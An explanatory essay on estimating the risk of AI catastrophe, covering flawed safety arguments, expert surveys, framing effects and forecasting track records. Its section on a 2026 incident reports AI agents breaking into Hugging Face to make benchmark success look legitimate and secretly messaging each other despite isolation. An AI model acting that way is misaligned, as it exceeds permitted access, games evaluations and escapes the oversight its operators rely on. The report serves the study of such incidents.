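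Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition, since no such catastrophe has happened. Kahneman and Klein regard even long-term political forecasting as close to impossible, though it has plenty of past cases to draw on. AI researchers do get quick feedback on other questions, such as whether a training method works or whether a model cheats on a test. Their hunches about next month's model may therefore deserve trust, but they can easily feel just as confident about their forecasts for 2100.

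This applies equally to researchers who feel sure that AI is safe and to those who feel sure that it is not. It applies only to their intuitions, because we can examine any arguments they offer.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turn their warning about hidden flaws into a formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

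P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these numbers that a safety report supplies.

Take a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

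A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. In 1954 American weapons physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

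Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An analysis of a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year, so an argument for safety can be flawed even when its conclusion is right.

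According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. A paper he wrote with Steven Giddings makes a stronger case by giving several arguments that do not all depend on the same physics. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

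The formula is hard to apply because hardly anyone knows what value to use for P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. If that risk is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer in the example falls from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. Some people also object that the reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out. They don't cancel out for AI, because people have described ways in which building powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.

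Correcting for the chance that the reasoning is wrong matters most for extreme estimates. It can raise or lower moderate ones, such as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 10% if AI progresses rapidly. With a one-in-five chance that the reasoning behind the 10% is wrong, the corrected figure is about 8% if the risk in that case is 1%, and 14% if it is 30%.

### What divides AI experts

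Some AI experts give extreme estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Suppose each has a 10% chance of having made a mistake, and the risk is 10% if he has. The formula turns 99% into about 90%, and zero into 1%, so the two still disagree widely after allowing for error.

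Field surveyed 111 people with experience or published work in machine learning to find out what explained such differences. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and noted which answers tended to go together. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tend to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

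These are tendencies, and many people do not fit into either camp. Of the sample, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still be worth working on.

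Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the body of the paper he describes the 21% as those who knew it well or fairly well. The table of results supports the description in the body, since it lists 63% as having never heard of the idea or having only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, but most of the experts knew almost nothing about an idea that is central to the case for worry.

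People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. However, the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers, for their part, were somewhat less familiar with technical ideas in machine learning.

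Field also ran a randomised trial, which is a better test of whether reading changes minds. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four short texts and then answered the nine questions again. The texts were a summary of the risks by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a control, an ordinary news article about AI. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed the trial, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the effects stories have on the public. The trial also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is a poor substitute for studying a subject.

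One reader who resisted said that trends "cannot be used to predict the future", and that by the same logic transistors would eventually become impossibly small. Another dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Experts can therefore reject a scenario because it reads like a story, much as other people reject a danger because it sounds like science fiction.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer, although the results do not show how much this mattered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that Field had also joined. His averages for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that it had only seven people. The survey helps show what experts disagree about, but surveys that reach thousands of researchers are a better guide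 to how many hold each view.

### Deaths, dread and consent

Specialists and the public can also disagree because they mean different things by "risk". In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both put nuclear power first. Experts in risk assessment put it 20th, behind swimming and X-rays.

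When Slovic's team asked lay people to estimate deaths in a normal year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 hazards, so an exaggerated death toll does not explain how they ranked it. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The lay rankings also reflected how much people dreaded a hazard, whether it might kill many people at once, whether those exposed had chosen it, and how well anyone understood it.

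In *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review of this work, Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and contained legitimate concerns. A death toll leaves out whether the victims agreed to the danger, and leaving that out is a value judgement that engineers have no special authority to make. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagreed in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected papers. He thought that when the public and the experts differ, the public is often wrong about the facts, partly because frightened people pay too little attention to probability. A government that follows their fears may spend money on a small danger when the same money would have saved more lives elsewhere.

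A person's view of a risk can reflect both a belief about how likely it is and an objection to how it was imposed. Suppose a man learns that a reactor near his home has a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down each year. If he hates the idea so much that he comes to believe the chance is 1 in 50, an expert can correct his mistake. If he accepts the 1 in 20,000 but objects that nobody asked him, he has made no error for a reactor expert to correct. Slovic's respondents probably did some of each. They expected a nuclear disaster to kill enormous numbers of people, which is a factual belief that evidence could change.

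The *Reactor Safety Study* left it to a wider section of society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. But people can consent to a danger only if they know roughly how large it is. Feynman thought the most serious effect of NASA's exaggerated confidence was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly. One of them was Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who died aboard *Challenger*.

### What an investigation adds

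A dramatic event usually reaches the public as a story before anyone has investigated it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, said the agents were so intent on passing the test that they broke in to get the solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. This simple story about cheating was wrong about the main motive.

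OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, examine records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They had already found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they mistakenly expected the scoring system to check how they got them too, so they aimed to make their success look legitimate.

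The difference matters to someone estimating how often AI systems will mislead the people overseeing them. Suppose she puts a 20% chance on the claim that such behaviour will be common in future models. She might consider stolen answers equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the first account would leave her estimate at 20%. If she thinks an elaborate effort to fool a scoring system is three times as likely if the claim is true, METR's account should raise her estimate to about 43%. The ratio of 3 is only her judgement, but she could not sensibly have chosen a ratio without knowing what the agents were trying to do. Neither account gives her much reason to believe that the agents hated people or wanted power for its own sake.

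The investigation is also relevant to how engineers combine safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Treating each agent as a separate risk in a safety calculation would have been a mistake, just as it is a mistake to treat two pumps as independent when the same mechanic services both.

METR's findings have limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all the records they read came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report covers what happened before and after, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR says the report discloses any other removals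 that were important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that wanting to keep companies cooperating affected some of its decisions about the text.

METR wants companies to record such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. A fuller record would give forecasters something closer to the list of 121 failed rockets, although a count of small incidents can help predict a catastrophe only if the two share causes.

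## How surveys turn expert opinion on AI into numbers

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so researchers who want a figure usually ask specialists for one. They choose whom to invite, and most of those people may not reply. Those who do reply interpret the question and pick a number. The researchers then summarize hundreds or thousands of answers as a single number, which a journalist may put in a headline. Choices at each stage affect the result, and in one experiment a different question format changed it by a factor of 750,000.

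### The 2026 panel

The most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which gave the estimates of 2% and 10% for AI catastrophe by 2100. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

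A cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, though it would have to be enormous. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in all of 2025. The experts thought an AI catastrophe, which would be far more extreme, was much less likely. The middle column below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), shows their estimates without assuming anything about the speed of progress.

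| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | No assumption | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could accurately report this survey as "Experts expect a major AI disaster" or "Experts put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%", and the two headlines would give readers very different impressions.

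The panel's experts gave a higher chance of a large accident than the public did (62% against 35%), but they were also more likely to expect a good result from AI overall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed the same panel a month earlier, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The popular picture of calm experts and a frightened public is therefore too simple, because it leaves out the experts' higher estimate of accident risk.

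One explanation is that experts expect AI to have larger effects of every kind. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026, the experts averaged 8.06 in 2026 and the public averaged 7.25. The two groups agreed about some harms, with about two-thirds of each expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

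In the next wave, in June and July 2026, experts answered questions about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected Americans' life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. In the experts' forecasts across the two waves, rapid progress adds ten years of life and makes a catastrophe five times as likely.

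### Who answers

The experts on LEAP's panel come from several fields. *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 of them: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. These groups' forecasts may differ less than their backgrounds suggest. When the institute compared the groups' forecasts of AI progress in the first three waves, it found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20.

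AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, instead tried to reach the whole field. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Half of the participants asked about the risk gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its website still lists the results as "coming soon".

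About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not answer, so the results could greatly overstate the field's concern if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only a third of the field, and the field's median would be below 5%.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a bias this large is unlikely. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in disgust at the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have joined the survey out of worry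 about them.

That last check is good evidence against campaigners having produced the result. But if people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same median as the whole sample, the figure may reflect little expertise. An AI researcher who has never considered the question might choose 5% because it is a natural way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a similar criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and wanted funders to pay for research on each risk instead. He had declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam,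 regretted taking part because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Grace replies that the guesses are useful even if they are unreliable. The survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. She adds that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well hear those of well-informed people. Her argument justifies taking the risk seriously enough to investigate it, but it doesn't justify treating 5% as a measurement, and she doesn't treat it as one.

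Dietterich's refusal also shows that sceptics may stay away on principle, a bias that the check on uninterested respondents cannot detect. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have reasons related to their opinions, though she thinks this is too high. Even if it were right, the effect would be modest. Of every 100 people invited, 15 answered and 85 did not, so 8 or 9 would have stayed away for such reasons. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share of researchers at 5% or more would fall from 50% to about 46%.

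Critics also objected to who was invited and to the funding. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Some of AI Impacts' money came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace says that such funding is easy to get, so there is little incentive to please funders, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The link is a reason to read the survey questions carefully, which anyone can do because AI Impacts publishes them.

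O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a survey that included open questions and had about 50% more respondents than the AI Impacts survey. Open questions let researchers raise their own concerns, which avoids van Erven's complaint about putting extinction into people's heads. But many people may consider a risk likely when asked about it, even if few mention it unprompted. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people invited to the University College London survey responded, and its organisers excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, but a low response rate is still a weakness, and having more respondents does not fix it. If worried people are twice as likely to answer, they will be just as overrepresented among 4,000 respondents as among 400.

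In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated various dangers and tried to change each other's minds over several months. Participants could leave before it ended. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and disease. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

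A reader commenting on the announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups differed in more than their expertise. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowing about AI gives little help in judging either of those risks, which suggests that a general outlook affected the answers. The arguments changed few minds, even though the institute paid people for persuading others.

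Selection bias is strongest when a survey covers people whose job is to reduce the danger. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered questions before an invitation-only meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers warned that most people in this line of work had already concluded that the risks were serious. They may still be right, and they have probably read more of the arguments than most AI researchers, but their median should not be taken as the view of AI experts in general.

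The Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares speak in March 2026 was more worried than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, even before the talk. On a question Kestin and Soares had adapted from that survey, the audience's median answer was ten times as high as the researchers'.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 1% |
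| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Experts | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 6% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any date | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | More than a tenth of humanity dead because of AI, by 2100 | 5% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people attending a meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
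| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people attending a talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, if companies go ahead largely unimpeded | 50% |

The three medians of 5% and 6% describe different events, so their similarity doesn't necessarily show agreement. Only the AI Impacts survey would count an AI that took permanent control without killing anyone. An AI-designed disease that killed a fifth of humanity would count for the 2026 panel, but probably not for the other two surveys.

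### What the question asks

The AI Impacts survey shows a clear framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every job better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, 69 years later.

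Because jobs are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the date forecast for every job should be no later than the date for every task. AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. "Every job" may make people think of surgeons and teachers, while "every task" sounds like a list of smaller problems that engineers can solve one at a time. Whatever the cause, a government that wanted to know how long it had to prepare could get either date from the same field in the same month, depending on which question it asked.

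The questions about extinction show a smaller effect of the same kind. AI Impacts asked some people for the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be lower. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake when they judged a diplomatic break more likely if the question, like a story, included a cause for it, a Russian invasion of Poland.

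Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. This assumption does raise estimates of risk. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster if such machines exist, and an 80% chance that they ever will, should put the overall chance at 4% (assuming that weaker machines pose no such risk). But the questions about extinction or disempowerment did not include this assumption, and their medians were still 5% or 10%, so the assumption cannot explain the main result.

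Grace accepts a different criticism, that nobody knows which disasters the respondents had in mind. Some of them commented on outcomes other than extinction. One of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that the future might still be good. Another wondered how much most people control their own time even today. When one question covers both extinction and disempowerment, headlines usually use the word "extinction".

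### Percentages and "1 in X"

People find small probabilities hard to express. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one group for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. Another group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) cites this 750,000-fold difference as a warning about how much wording can matter.

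If the effect is real, the usual format may exaggerate small risks, because people asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. The other format could equally have pushed answers down, because the lightning example gives people a very small number to start from, and they will give an even smaller one for an event that feels much less likely than being struck by lightning. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A better test would use four groups, with each format tested both with and without the examples.

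Neither answer deserves much trust. An answer as low as 1 in 15 million runs into Ord and colleagues' warning about hidden flaws.

Grace doubts that the effect explains her 5%. She argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, although they had had more time to notice such a mistake. These are good arguments against a simple rounding error, but weaker ones against the possibility that the percentage format makes people feel they should give any real danger a few per cent.

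Experts' credentials and training may make them less sensitive to a question's format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public. Another participant in the discussion replied that the effect on experts could still be huge, because an expert's answer could change by a factor of 10,000 and still shift far less than the public's. The 2026 panel is somewhat reassuring, because its median expert put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% (1 in 1,250) if progress is slow, which means at least half of the experts were willing to answer well below 1%.

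### A question about other people's answers

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked each member to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

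A prediction of a vote is different from a probability, as anyone who follows elections knows. A forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through what the mistake could do to the panel's figure. Take an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. The share she should expect on average is

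(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

or 36%, well above the 23% that she believes. The same sum can be done backwards. If she had given the panel's average answer of 23%, and had the same opinion of her colleagues, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

Few people probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of that described the scenarios. One superforecaster later said that he had misread it, and others may have misread it without noticing. Nobody can now tell how many panellists gave their own probability and how many predicted a vote, so the institute's correction to the report's wording could not recover what they believed.

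The institute asked in this way because it wants to score its forecasters. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also argued that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this mistake did not greatly affect them. titotal accepts both points but would have asked for the probability directly and then added a second question that could be scored. That seems better, because an answer that can be scored is of little use to readers if it doesn't tell them what they want to know.

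The mistake does not affect the panel's 2026 estimates of catastrophe, which rest on separate questions. But combining the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress into one figure requires knowing how likely each kind of progress is, and the 23% can't be used for that. The experts' 5% estimate, which doesn't assume a particular pace of progress, is safer to use.

### From many answers to one headline

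Researchers usually report the median, or middle answer. For the AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce these two figures. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 60%, the median would stay the same, but the mean would rise to 24.2%. Both the median and the mean are correct summaries, so a campaigner can truthfully attribute whichever one she prefers to "experts".

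Forecasts of dates need more processing. AI Impacts asked each person for only a few points, such as the chance that machines will do every task by a certain year. Analysts then draw a curve through each person's points and combine thousands of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. A date like 2047 therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices.

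Headlines can also leave out a condition attached to a forecast. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without the condition. An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so she would think it more likely that AGI would not have arrived by then.

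Journalists simplify the results further. VentureBeat's headline, *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, used the question about tasks, which gave a date almost seventy years earlier than the question about jobs. Scientific American notes that many headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording leaves out the possibility of disempowerment and presents the middle of a very wide range of answers as a shared belief. Specialists also complain about summaries. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that a Forecasting Research Institute blog post had lost the nuance of the institute's full report. The company has a commercial interest in how people see its forecasters, but readers can check the complaint by comparing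 the two documents.

A single person's estimate can easily get more attention than a survey of thousands. In September 2026, CBS News put Evan Hubinger's estimate in a headline: *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His reasons may be worth hearing, but readers can't tell from the number alone how many of his colleagues agree.

Some surveys ask what should be done. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is useful to a politician, but it cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because one researcher might want to slow down over a 1% risk of extinction and another over a near-certain loss of jobs.

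Survey results now also reach the public through AI models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute takes models' forecasts more seriously, partly because one model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. Its group of four leading models gave a 12.3% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, more than double the experts' 5%. The higher figure may rest on reasons worth examining, but to the extent that a chatbot is repeating the experts, someone who has already read the survey should not count its answer as additional evidence.

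## How well experts and science fiction writers have predicted

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100. But many of these forecasters have also predicted events in the nearer future, and science fiction writers have published predictions for more than a century, so both groups have some kind of track record.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual measure of a forecast is its Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

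Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81. A person who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so anyone whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

Scoring a prediction requires a probability, a deadline and an event that people can check. "Computers will transform medicine" has none of these and can hardly turn out false. People also forget misses, so someone who gets 15 of 300 predictions right has a poor record but can still look impressive. Once an event has happened, an ambiguous old remark seems to have meant exactly that event. Pundits and novelists both benefit from these problems. Forecasting tournaments avoid most of them by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every answer that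 events have settled.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put 172 questions to 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025 events had settled 38 of them, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

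| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each percentage as a single forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Someone who had answered 50% to all four questions would have scored better than either group.

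The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but their lead is easy to overstate. If the likelihood ratios for the four rows are multiplied together, the results are about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. That calculation treats the rows as independent, but better language models helped produce all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

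Experts also expected more change than superforecasters did in green technology, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when that technology is about to advance quickly. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

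Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two trivial rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, a specialist whose forecast departs from the trend ought to have a good reason.

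Taking the median of everyone's answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. This works because individual errors partly cancel. If the right answer is 100 and five people guess 70, 90, 95, 120 and 140, they miss by 21 on average, but their median misses by only 5. If they all guess too low, at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the median misses by 40, the same as their average miss. A median can't remove an error that everybody shares, as the Olympiad forecasts show. The tournament medians were probably slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the trend.

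The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term fears to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. As a group, the experts were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters and also less surprised by AI. The individual results give little reason to treat the experts' better guesses about exam scores as support for their worry. They don't show that the sceptics are right either, and 38 questions over three years are a limited test. The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

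### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT made language models famous. A later survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the answers after the year ended. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. If enthusiasm or fear had badly distorted their judgement, we would expect them to have predicted more progress than occurred.

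| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
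| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

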